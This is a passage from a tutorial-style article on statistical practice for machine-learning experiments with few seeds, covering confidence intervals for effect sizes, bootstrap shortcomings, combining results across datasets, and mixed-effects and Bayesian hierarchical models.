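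The distribution used for the interval also has to match how researchers estimated the noise. Kang, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Accurate Confidence Interval Estimation for Non-Centrality Parameters and Effect Size Indices* that intervals based on the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which treats the noise as known, contain the true value too rarely when the noise is estimated from the same data. They recommend a bootstrap for their own effect size, but three values are too few for that.

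### Why d ± 1.96 standard errors breaks down

Many papers and programs use an approximate interval, d ± 1.96 × SE. For paired data, one common version of the standard error is

SE = √(1/n + d² / (2(n − 1))),

and another has 2n in place of 2(n − 1). With 100 pairs the two are almost identical. The next table compares them with the exact method for three sets of three pairs. The hand detector is the one that gained 8.7 points with p = 0.07.

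| Method | Pilot, d_z = 1.26 | Hand detector, d_z = 2.06 | STaR, d_z = 8.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, noncentral t | −0.40 to 2.82 | −0.12 to 4.21 | 1.15 to 15.5 |
| 1.96 × SE, with 2n | −0.26 to 2.78 | 0.06 to 4.06 | 1.51 to 14.6 |
| 1.96 × SE, with 2(n − 1) | −0.41 to 2.94 | −0.25 to 4.37 | 0.08 to 16.0 |
| 4.303 × SE, with 2(n − 1) | −2.42 to 4.94 | −3.02 to 7.14 | −9.43 to 25.5 |

The version with 2(n − 1) comes close to the exact interval for the pilot only by coincidence. With three pairs, it excludes zero only when d_z is above 5.7 (p = 0.01), while the version with 2n excludes zero when d_z is above 1.9 (p = 0.08). Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the hand detector by using different versions of the approximate formula.

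Replacing 1.96 with the t multiplier (4.303 for three pairs), which is right for the raw difference, makes the interval for d worse. With three pairs, the standard error is about d/2 for large d, so 4.303 standard errors is more than twice d and the interval includes zero whatever the data.

The approximation fails because it needs a standard error for d_z, and with three pairs the true variance of d_z is infinite, even though the formula still returns a finite number. For four pairs, or three unpaired runs per method, Gross and Möller's exact standard error for the corrected effect size is finite, but it grows so fast with the effect size that the interval of the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors always includes zero. The approximation works well in their example of 395 students, where the approximate and exact intervals both run from −0.11 to 0.40.

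Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) checked the approximation on a more typical machine-learning dataset in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*. They compared two rules for combining a robot's laser readings into a map of which grid cells contain obstacles. In simulation, they ran each condition 15 times and calculated nine effect sizes, with intervals from the 2(n − 1) version and the t multiplier for 15 runs, 2.145. They then recalculated the intervals with the noncentral t distribution.

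The approximate and exact limits differed by at most 0.59. This difference occurred for a d of −14.93, where the approximate interval was −21.00 to −8.85 and the exact one was −20.41 to −9.44. None of the study's conclusions changed. Most of the difference comes from the t multiplier, since using 1.96 instead would have given −20.5 to −9.4. The check supports using the approximation with 15 runs but not with three, where the same formula can never exclude zero.

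Berlenko and Krinkin's results also show why the raw interval should come first. Accuracy differed by only 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet d was 13.5. In a separate test, a route planner succeeded 99.8% of the time with either kind of map.

They also found an error that no confidence interval across runs could reveal. In their first experiment with several robots, the newer rule produced maps with boundaries 12% sharper than the older rule's. After they adjusted the two rules to respond equally strongly to a single reading, the newer rule's boundaries were 22% less sharp. The mismatch had affected all 15 runs in the same way, so it added nothing to the spread between them.

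### What error bars cover

Many papers draw error bars of one standard error or one standard deviation and leave readers to treat them as intervals. With three runs, the coverage of mean ± c standard errors has a simple formula:

coverage = c / √(c² + 2).

For one standard error, c is 1 and the coverage is 1/√3, or 58%. One standard deviation equals √3 standard errors, so c is √3 and the coverage is √(3/5), or 77%. The table assumes normal noise and includes the bootstrap for comparison.

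| Interval around the mean | Coverage, 3 runs | Coverage, 4 runs | Coverage, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard error | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| ± 1 standard deviation | 77% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| ± 1.96 standard errors | 81% | 86% | 95% |
| "95%" percentile bootstrap | 75% | about 80% | 95% |
| 95% t interval | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the program divides by n instead of n − 1, the 77% falls to 71%.

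The range "± 1 standard deviation" around the mean contains the next run 52% of the time with three runs and 56% with four. Some readers expect about two-thirds, but the coverage is lower because both the mean and the standard deviation are uncertain.

Separate error bars for two methods also don't give an interval for the difference between them. If two methods have three unpaired runs each, equal spread, and one-standard-error bars that just fail to touch, Student's t-test gives p = 0.23, or p = 0.07 if the bars show one standard deviation instead. For paired runs, the bars can overlap heavily even when the new method wins by the same margin on every seed. A paper that compares two methods should therefore plot the differences.

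### Why the bootstrap is too narrow

The *percentile bootstrap* draws n values at random from the n observed differences, with repeats allowed, and averages them. After doing this thousands of times, it takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends it for data that don't suit the standard formulas, and correctly says to resample seeds or runs rather than the observations within them. It also warns that the sample has to represent the population, which three runs usually don't.

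Three differences can be resampled in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways. One of these resamples repeats the smallest difference three times, which gives the lowest possible average. That resample is 1/27, or 3.7%, of the total, which is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile of the averages is the smallest difference itself. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the largest difference, so the 95% interval is the range of the data.

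If the noise is symmetric, each observed difference is equally likely to fall above or below the true one. The range of the three observed differences misses the true difference only when all three fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so the coverage is 75%. Every confidence level above 92.6% gives this same interval, so asking for a higher level doesn't improve the coverage.

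With four values there are 256 bootstrap resamples. One contains only the smallest value, and four contain it three times along with the second smallest. These five have the lowest averages and make up 2.0% of the total, just short of 2.5%, so the lower limit of the 95% bootstrap interval is the next lowest average, which lies inside the range of the four values. That range has 87.5% coverage, so the narrower bootstrap interval must have less. With normal noise it has about 80%.

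The pilot's bootstrap interval, 0.002 to 0.035, excludes zero. A bootstrap interval always does when all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time even if the two methods are identical. This explains why nearly all the real changes in *When +1% Is Not Enough* had bootstrap intervals above zero.

Skewed noise can lower the coverage much further. For the invented method that wins on all three seeds in 73% of experiments despite a true average gain of zero, the bootstrap interval contains the true average only 27% of the time.

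### Corrected bootstraps

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) bootstrap adjusts for skew. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests it as a refinement when the percentile interval looks asymmetric. BCa changes only which percentiles of the resampled averages become the limits. Every resampled average lies between the smallest and largest observed values, so the BCa interval can't extend beyond them. For the pilot, BCa gives 0.002 to 0.034, slightly narrower than the uncorrected interval.

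Owen (2025) shows in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that, with two values, the BCa interval is only as wide as the gap between them, while the t interval, which is exact for normal data, is 12.7 times as wide.

The *bootstrap t* method has the opposite problem and makes the interval too wide. It calculates a t statistic for every resample and uses these statistics to set the multipliers. If a resample contains only one value, repeated, its standard deviation is zero and its t is infinite. With three different values, t is minus infinity when only the smallest is drawn and plus infinity when only the largest is drawn. Each happens in 3.7% of resamples, again more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from minus infinity to infinity.

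Owen proposes random weights that are never zero, which keeps the interval finite. In simulations with ten values from a strongly skewed distribution, the method's coverage was 93%, compared with 94% for the ordinary bootstrap t, 90% for the t interval and 88% for BCa. Owen considers 90% unacceptably low next to the better methods. The weighted version may therefore be the better choice for ten or more skewed runs. With three runs, no method can estimate a tail that none of the runs reached.

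Other comparisons favour the t interval over the common bootstraps in small samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) tested intervals for the average of nine measures of how well software outlines structures in medical images. With ten values, the t interval had significantly better coverage than the percentile, basic and BCa bootstraps on every measure. With 25, it differed only from BCa, and only in some comparisons. Owen also describes a 2023 study by L'Ecuyer and colleagues that tried three methods on 2,400 numerical integration tasks. A method failed a task if its 95% interval covered the true value fewer than 927 times in 1,000. The percentile bootstrap failed on 1,698 tasks, the bootstrap t on 81 and the t interval on 3. Those data were nearly symmetric, which suits the t interval.

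Large-sample theory correctly predicts that the percentile bootstrap's coverage is too low, but underestimates the shortfall for three runs. A formula in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) implies that, for normal data, the coverage of a 95% interval from n runs is about 39/n percentage points too low. For three runs, this gives a coverage of 82%, but the true figure is 75%.

A paper can still report the range from the smallest to the largest difference as a confidence interval if it states the correct confidence level. For the median difference, that level is 75% with three pairs, 87.5% with four and 93.75% with five, whatever the shape of the noise. With six pairs it reaches 96.9%, so a researcher with six seeds can report the range as a 95% interval.

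### The interval and the t-test use the same evidence

A 95% t interval for the mean difference excludes zero exactly when the paired t-test gives p below 0.05. With three pairs, both happen when the mean is more than 4.303 standard errors from zero. Reporting an effect size with this interval is therefore not a way around a non-significant test, although papers sometimes present it as one.

The same is true of the noncentral t interval for d_z, though this is less obvious. The t statistic can be written as

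T = (Z + δ) / √V,

where Z is a standard normal variable and V is the estimated variance divided by the true variance. Raising δ raises T for every combination of Z and V, so F(t; δ), the share of experiments with a result of t or lower, falls steadily as δ rises. Kang and colleagues rely on the same property of the noncentral chi-squared distribution.

The lower limit is the δ at which F(t; δ) = 0.975. Because F falls as δ rises, this limit is above zero exactly when F(t; 0) is greater than 0.975. F(t; 0) is the ordinary t distribution used in the test, so this happens exactly when the observed t lies in its top 2.5%. Similarly, the upper limit is below zero exactly when t lies in the bottom 2.5%. The interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. The argument holds for any number of pairs, and for Cohen's d with Student's test.

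For a given number of pairs, the interval for d_z depends only on t, so a reader can calculate it from the p-value and the sign of the difference alone.

The raw interval also shows the size of the difference in the metric's units. It is the set of all true differences that the t-test would not reject at the 0.05 level. For the pilot, that set includes zero, a loss of 0.02 and a gain of 0.06, but not a gain of 0.08. A p-value of 0.16 alone doesn't show this range. The raw interval can also support a claim that two methods perform about equally well, if the researchers set a margin for negligible differences in advance and the whole interval lies within it. Afrin and Shihab set no such margin for the pilot.

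The same construction works with the exact sign-flip test. The 95% interval contains every proposed true difference that, when subtracted from all three paired differences, gives a p-value of at least 0.05. With three pairs the p-value is never below 0.25, so the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. The t interval is finite only because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

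## Combining results across datasets

A new method can do slightly better on every dataset without a significant result on any of them. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, imagines one algorithm beating another on 1,000 datasets, with no single difference significant. Chance could explain any one of those wins but not all 1,000. For the same reason, analyzing six datasets together can detect a gain that six separate tests miss.

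### Six datasets with three seeds each

Suppose researchers train a new method and a baseline on each of six datasets, with three paired seeds per dataset, and measure the new method's gain over the baseline in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mean gain | Standard deviation of the paired differences | 95% t interval | t-test p | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.3 to 3.7 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
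| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | −2.2 to 3.8 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | −2.0 to 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.8 to 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.7 to 3.7 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.3 to 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Every interval includes zero, and correcting for six tests raises every exact p-value to 1.0. Yet the new method has a higher average on all six datasets, with a mean gain of 0.93 points.

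### Two intervals for the average gain

The precision of the 0.93-point estimate depends on what the researchers want to generalise to. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, separates *fixed* factors, whose specific values are of interest, from *random* factors, whose values are a sample from a larger set. Seeds are a random factor because no particular seed is of interest, but datasets can be either fixed or random.

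If the six datasets are fixed, the question is what average gain new training runs on these same datasets would show. Only seed noise matters, and all six datasets help to estimate it:

1. Average the six variances: (1.00 + 1.44 + 1.96 + 0.81 + 1.21 + 0.64) / 6 = 1.18. The pooled standard deviation is the square root, 1.08.
2. Divide by the square root of the 18 differences to get the standard error: 1.08 / √18 = 0.256.
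3. Count two degrees of freedom per dataset, 12 in all, which gives a multiplier of 2.179.
4. The interval is 0.93 ± 2.179 × 0.256, or 0.38 to 1.49.

This *new-runs interval* doesn't require equal noise across the six datasets. Allowing for unequal noise lowers the degrees of freedom to about 10.6 and changes the interval only slightly, to 0.37 to 1.50. Combining datasets helps mainly by increasing the degrees of freedom, which reduces the multiplier from 4.303 for one dataset with three seeds to about half that for all six. The combined experiment has 80% power to detect an average gain of about 0.72 standard deviations of the paired differences, compared with 3.26 for a single dataset.

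If the six datasets are a sample, the goal is to estimate the method's average gain on similar datasets. Each dataset now supplies one observation, its mean gain. The six means have a standard deviation of 0.388, so their average has a standard error of 0.158. With five degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.571, and the *new-datasets interval* runs from 0.53 to 1.34.

The new-datasets interval is for the broader question, so it would normally be wider, but here it is narrower by luck. Seed noise alone should spread the six means by about 1.08 / √3 = 0.63 points, but their spread is only 0.39. Even if the true gain were the same on every dataset, the means would fall this close together in only about 15% of experiments. A cautious researcher would report the wider interval as well.

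The two intervals differ when the gain depends on the dataset. The right-hand column below has the same average gain and seed noise as before, but most of the gain comes from one dataset.

| | Even gains | One dominant dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gains on the six datasets | 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.4, 1.0, 0.7 | 3.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Average gain | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| New-runs interval | 0.38 to 1.49 | 0.38 to 1.49 |
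| New-datasets interval | 0.53 to 1.34 | −0.45 to 2.31 |
| All 18 differences treated as independent datasets | 0.45 to 1.42 | 0.17 to 1.70 |

When one of the six datasets accounts for most of the average gain, the method almost certainly improves the average across those six, but the results provide little evidence about its average gain on a seventh.

The last row of the table shows a common mistake, which is to put all 18 differences into one t-test with 17 degrees of freedom, as if they came from 18 datasets. In the right-hand column, the resulting interval is entirely above zero, while the new-datasets interval includes zero. Suppose the true gains average zero over all possible datasets but vary as much between datasets as the paired differences vary between seeds. This test then gives a false positive 17% of the time, and 25% if the true gains vary twice as much. Running more seeds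 on the same six datasets would make this worse, because the test would treat each additional difference as another dataset.

### Joint tests

A joint test leads to the same conclusion as the intervals. The new method does better on all six datasets, so the sign test, the sign-flip test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test all give p = 0.031, the lowest possible value for six observations. A t-test on the six means gives p = 0.002, and one based on the pooled seed noise gives p = 0.003. The p-values of 1.0 came from testing the datasets one at a time, and testing them jointly is enough to detect the improvement without an effect size.

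An exact test can also use the individual seeds. The 18 paired differences have 262,144 sign patterns, so the smallest attainable p-value is about 0.000008. For the example, the sign-flip p-value is about 0.003 by a normal approximation. Counting 18 differences is valid here because the null hypothesis is only that the methods do not differ on these six datasets.

The sign test does not use the sizes of the gains, which reduces its power. If the true gain were 0.93 points on every dataset, the new method would win on all six in about 65% of repeated experiments, while the t-test with pooled noise would be significant in about 92%. If the new method loses on one of the six datasets, the sign test's p-value rises to 0.22.

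Combining p-values is a weaker option if they come from two-sided tests, because a two-sided p-value doesn't depend on which method won. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. For the six two-sided p-values in the first table, it gives a combined p-value of 0.22. With one-sided p-values for a gain, it gives 0.023, or about 0.045 after doubling for a two-sided test.

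Demšar recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two algorithms over many datasets, with one average score per algorithm and dataset. The sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many runs go into each average. The test doesn't separately account for variation between runs. It only requires the averages to be reliable, and with three seeds, noise in the averages mostly reduces the test's power.

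Demšar's three objections to a t-test on dataset means apply equally to the new-datasets interval. One point of accuracy may not mean the same thing on different datasets. The gains may not follow a normal distribution, and a handful of datasets is too few to check. A single outlier also inflates the standard error. The dominant-dataset example illustrates this last objection, since the t-test on its means gives p = 0.14 while the signed-rank test still gives 0.031. Both results are correct because the method wins consistently but the size of its average gain is uncertain. Averages make most sense for related problems measured in the same way, such as the same diagnosis at several hospitals.

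Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test is too lenient in places. It lists 5 wins out of 5 and 7 out of 8 as significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test, but the exact p-values are 0.063 and 0.070. The paper's example compares a decision-tree learner with and without tuning on 14 datasets. It counts 11 wins as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.057. The signed-rank test is significant on the same data.

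Some papers count only the datasets on which a difference is significant. Demšar found this practice in 4% to 16% of the relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference each year from 1999 to 2003. He argues that it makes the comparison less reliable because it ignores small wins even when they are consistent. In the six-dataset example, the count would be zero.

The signed-rank test is still used for this purpose. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) describes it as suitable for two models and uses the Friedman test for more than two. The Friedman test ranks all the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. If it finds a difference, researchers often use the same ranks to compare pairs of methods. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets this way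 and found that the verdict for some pairs depended on which other classifiers were included. A third method that scores between two others pushes their ranks further apart, even though their scores don't change. A signed-rank test on the two methods alone, with a correction for the number of pairs, avoids this flaw.

### Averaging standardised effect sizes

The six d_z values in the example average 0.86. Averaging doesn't remove the small-sample bias, because all six values share it. Applying the correction factor of 0.564 reduces the average to 0.49. The average also has infinite variance, because each value does, so one dataset with three nearly equal differences can dominate it.

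A more reliable calculation divides the average gain by the standard deviation pooled across datasets, which gives 0.93 / 1.08 = 0.86. Multiplying by 0.936, the correction factor for 12 degrees of freedom, gives 0.81. This assumes that seed noise is similar on all the datasets.

The two corrected values, 0.49 and 0.81, are far apart because the example's standard deviations range only from 0.8 to 1.4. Standard deviations from three seeds would normally vary much more, even if the true noise were the same on every dataset, and a few very small ones would inflate the uncorrected average. The factor of 0.564 allows for extreme values that the example doesn't contain.

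Averaging d also gives the most influence to datasets with little noise. Suppose a method gains 0.2 points on a dataset with a standard deviation of 0.1 and loses 3 points on one with a standard deviation of 3. The values of d are 2 and −1, so the average d is +0.5, even though the method loses 1.4 points on average. Standard deviations differ by this much between real benchmarks. In the BERT experiments of Knopov and Shvai, a d of 1 would correspond to 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 points on another.

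Medical researchers who pool studies usually weight each one by the inverse of its variance, so that precise studies count for more. With three seeds, this fails because the variance estimates are mostly noise. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance on 9.5% of datasets, and those datasets receive more than ten times the weight they should. With six datasets, there is a 45% chance that at least one is overweighted this much.

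In the example, suppose dataset D had a sample standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.9. If the true standard deviation is 0.9, a sample value this low occurs about 1% of the time. Dataset D would then get 96% of the weight, and the weighted average would fall from 0.85 to 0.42 points. Its 95% interval would be 0.31 to 0.54, which excludes the unweighted average of 0.93.

Weighting each d_z by the inverse of its approximate variance is also flawed, because the formula gives a larger d_z a higher variance. Dataset D, with the smallest effect, would get 1.8 times the weight of dataset A, with the largest. Equal weights are safer for either kind of effect size when every dataset has the same small number of seeds.

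### The stratified bootstrap and the interquartile mean

Reinforcement-learning researchers often test on dozens of games with a few runs per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) developed tools for this situation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* and released them as a software library, rliable. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of these runs to see how much published comparisons could vary.

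"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game, calculates the overall score, and repeats this thousands of times. For the overall score, it prefers the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It first puts the scores on a common scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human.

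The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. One game with an enormous score can dominate the mean, while the median would not change if nearly half of the games had a score of zero. The median is also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues took one algorithm's scores, raised a copy by a known percentage, and checked how many runs it took to detect the difference. With the median, it took about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. With the interquartile mean, it took far fewer. But the interquartile mean can discard the games on which a method makes a difference, if those are the easiest or the hardest.

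Bootstrap intervals are much more accurate for scores pooled over games than for a single game, but with three runs per game they are still too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues drew 10,000 small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm and checked how often the 95% interval contained the value from all 200. Pooled scores needed about 5 to 10 runs per game for coverage near 95%, compared with at least 20 to 30 for a single game.

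The stratified bootstrap's interval for the mean is too narrow because resampling n values with replacement produces means whose variance is, on average, only (n − 1)/n of what it should be. With three runs per dataset, this fraction is two-thirds, so the bootstrap's standard error is √(2/3), or 82%, of the right size. In the six-dataset example, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.52 to 1.34 instead of 0.38 to 1.49. With normal noise, its coverage is about 86% for six datasets and never rises above 89%, however many datasets there are. More runs per dataset raise the coverage, which reaches 92% with five runs and 94% with ten when there are many datasets.

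Researchers still use the method with three runs per task. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies it to 56 Atari games with three seeds each, resampling the 168 runs 50,000 times. By the calculation above, its nominal 95% interval for the mean has about 89% coverage, and more resamples can't raise that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, refers readers to Agarwal and colleagues for intervals on scores that combine several tasks.

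The stratified bootstrap keeps the list of games fixed, so its interval reflects only how much the result would vary with new runs on those games. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games to estimate how much the result would vary with a different set of tasks. This made the intervals much wider because performance varies greatly from game to game.

The choice of what to resample in a bootstrap can matter far more than the choice of resampling method. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this for AI agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark has 15 apps and 387 kinds of task, and each task can appear in many configurations that differ in data, visual theme and starting screen. The agent attempts each configuration several times. In simulations based on real results, they compared the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

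| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and tasks | 95% |

Resampling only the attempts treats the set of tasks as fixed. Because D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps deliberately, they never resample them. Even their widest interval therefore applies only to those apps, not to phone apps in general. All the attempts come from the same trained model, so they are repeated evaluations rather than different training seeds.

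Resampling the right unit doesn't help if there are too few units. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the percentile bootstrap's coverage was erratic and often below 95% when there were fewer than 50 test items and accuracy was 80% or higher.

### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* puts seed noise and differences between datasets into one equation. For the six-dataset example, it would be

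Dᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where Dᵢⱼ is the paired difference for seed j on dataset i, μ is the average gain over all such datasets, aᵢ is the amount by which the true gain on dataset i differs from that average, and eᵢⱼ is seed noise. If aᵢ has standard deviation τ and eᵢⱼ has standard deviation σ, the squared standard error of the average gain is

τ²/6 + σ²/18.

The interval for new runs leaves out the first term, while the interval for new datasets includes both terms. Unlike the simple formulas, the model can also handle missing runs and unequal numbers of seeds.

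The model estimates τ poorly when there are few datasets. In the example with even gains, the variance of the six means is 0.15, but seed noise alone should contribute 0.39, so the estimate of τ² is −0.24. A variance can't be negative, so the software sets it to zero. The model then includes no variation between datasets and gives the same standard error as treating all 18 differences as independent. Researchers who fit this model should check whether the estimated variation between datasets is zero before they generalise to new ones.

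Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, extend these models to include further sources of variation. They fit one model in which two methods have the same average and another in which the averages differ, then compare how well the two models explain the scores. Their example is a published technique for fine-tuning BART, a language model that writes summaries. They score the summaries with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference.

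The first comparison was between the best model trained with the new technique and the best baseline model. The new technique scored 44.72 and the baseline 44.15, with p below 0.0001. That p-value comes from a large number of test summaries but only two trained models, so it gives little evidence of whether the difference would hold after retraining. The second comparison included all 30 runs of the new technique, covering three strengths of its main setting, two types of noise and five seeds. The technique's average fell to 41.06, below the baseline's 44.15, again with p below 0.0001. The strength setting accounted for 15% of the variance in scores and the seeds for 0.7%.

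One of the three strengths worked badly, but a user who tried all three would avoid it, so the reversal doesn't mean that the technique is worse when tuned. Williams treats such settings as already tuned, which suits a user who can run the search. Hagmann and colleagues' result is more relevant to someone who must pick a strength without testing it.

They also tried a second dataset, on which the original paper had reported a ROUGE-1 gain of about 6 points without specifying how it divided the data into training and test sets. With another group's division, only one of three ROUGE measures improved significantly, and the effect was small. Running more seeds on the original division would not have revealed this difference.

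### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the data, so it can give a probability that one method is better. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) develop a version for many datasets in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. Their model assumes that each dataset has its own true gain and its own noise, and that the true gains come from a common distribution with heavy tails, which keeps one unusual dataset from distorting the rest. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on the same approach, recommends it over a signed-rank analysis, which ranks the mean from each dataset and ignores how uncertain that mean is.

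The model pulls the estimate for each dataset towards the overall average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. In a simplified version with normal distributions,

estimated gain = w × dataset mean + (1 − w) × overall mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/3)

for three seeds. With one dominant dataset, w is about 0.77, so the gain of 3.6 points shrinks to 3.0 and the gain of 0.2 rises to about 0.4. With even gains, τ is estimated at zero and all six estimates become 0.93. The table of six separate results would then have suggested differences between datasets that the data do not support.

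Shrinkage makes estimates for individual datasets more accurate. In simulations with only five datasets, Corani and colleagues found that it halved the average squared error, which corresponds to reducing a typical error from 1.9 points to 1.3.

The model also uses a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter, by default one percentage point in either direction. It estimates how likely a new dataset is to show a practical gain, a practical loss or neither. *Time for a change* compares two variants of a decision-tree method on 54 datasets. A signed-rank test found a highly significant difference, but the hierarchical model gave a probability of practical equivalence that rounds to 1. Under the default range, the average gain of 0.93 points in the six-dataset example would also be too small to matter, although every joint test finds it significant.

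The stricter standard gives the hierarchical model less power. In simulations with 50 datasets, it detected real differences less often than the signed-rank test, especially differences just outside the region. However, when the true average difference was half a point, the signed-rank test declared a difference in about 25% of simulations, and the hierarchical model never did.

*Is the Best Better?* (2020) applies the model to language processing, and Williams (2026) recommends Bayesian methods of this kind. Neither establishes how well the model works with three seeds and six datasets. Corani and colleagues had 100 scores per dataset, from repeatedly splitting the data into training and test sets, and tested the model's conclusions with at least ten datasets. Six datasets provide little information about τ, so the conclusion for a new dataset depends more on the starting assumptions. A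 researcher should rerun the analysis with other plausible assumptions and report whether the conclusion changes.

### When six datasets are not six observations

All the joint methods assume that the datasets provide separate evidence, but benchmarks often share data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N, which Du used as two datasets in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, contain the same images with different labels. If six datasets were really three pairs of near-copies, winning on all six would count as only three wins, and the sign test's p-value would be 0.25 instead of 0.031.

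Partial overlap also matters. If the true gains on any two datasets have a correlation of r, then q datasets measure the population average only as well as

q / (1 + (q − 1)r)

independent ones, leaving seed noise aside. Six datasets with a correlation of 0.2 are worth three, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.7. Researchers can't estimate r from a single comparison, so they have to judge the overlap from where the data came from. Grouping closely related datasets and averaging within each group is a simple precaution.

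Evaluating each trained model on six benchmarks creates a more serious problem. The example assumed separate training on each dataset, which gives 18 independent paired differences. If each seed instead produces one model per method, there are only three pairs of models, and one lucky run can raise all six scores at once, so a method may win on every benchmark because of the same luck. The right analysis for new runs is to average the six differences within each seed and compute the t interval from the three averages. The pre-pretraining study in the first section reports its gains this way.

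Fine-tuning is an intermediate case. Researchers may train separately on each dataset but start every run from the same pretrained model. Even if the runs are otherwise independent, any advantage the new method has with that model appears on all six datasets, and neither interval accounts for this. The result holds for that pretrained model, and extending it to others would require runs from several pretrained models.

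Choosing datasets after seeing the results can make a new method look consistently better when it is not. Suppose two methods perform equally well, and a researcher compares them on eight datasets, then reports six on which the new method won. The chance of at least six wins among the eight is 14%, compared with a 1.6% chance of winning on all six datasets if they were chosen in advance. With ten datasets to choose from, the chance of at least six wins rises to 38%.

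Choosing the best settings separately for each dataset has a similar effect if the researcher reports the same scores that guided the choice. Agarwal and colleagues describe SUNRISE, a reinforcement-learning method whose published score for each game was the best of eight settings with three runs each. They applied the same procedure to its baseline, using a dummy setting that changed nothing, and reproduced much of the reported improvement. With normal noise, the best of eight three-run averages is on average 0.82 single-run standard deviations above the true value. Averaging over more games narrows the interval around the inflated average but doesn't reduce the bias, because every game has it.

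## Getting a firmer answer from the same computing budget

Researchers who cannot add more runs can still narrow a t interval by reducing its multiplier or the noise. Pairing runs by seed reduces the noise but raises the multiplier, so with three seeds it can widen the interval.

### When pairing by seed pays

Let X be the new method's score and Y the baseline's score for the same seed. The difference X − Y departs from its average by X's deviation minus Y's deviation. Squaring this and averaging over seeds gives

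Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

When two methods run on the same seeds, their scores are positively correlated if seeds that help one tend to help the other. If both sets of scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation is r, the difference between paired scores has variance 2σ²(1 − r). With independent seeds, the variance is 2σ², so a correlation of 0.9 removes 90% of it.

The cost is in degrees of freedom. Three runs per method give four degrees of freedom unpaired and two paired, which raises the multiplier from 2.776 to 4.303. The sample standard deviation also averages 0.940 of the true one with four degrees of freedom and 0.886 with two. The two designs give intervals of the same average width when

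4.303 × 0.886 × √(1 − r) = 2.776 × 0.940,

so r = 0.53. With four seeds the break-even correlation is 0.36. Both values are close to the ones calculated earlier from power.

| Correlation between paired scores | Average half-width, 3 seeds | Average half-width, 4 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.11 | 2.07 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.47 |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Unpaired design, independent seeds | 2.13 | 1.66 |

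The half-widths are in standard deviations of a single run's score. Pairing uncorrelated scores widens the three-seed interval by 46%.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a government to set tax policy in a simulated economy, with and without a basic income for citizens, using 22 shared seeds for each of three training objectives. Correlations between runs that shared a seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output and wealth inequality. Under one objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval, −0.097 to 0.018, included zero.

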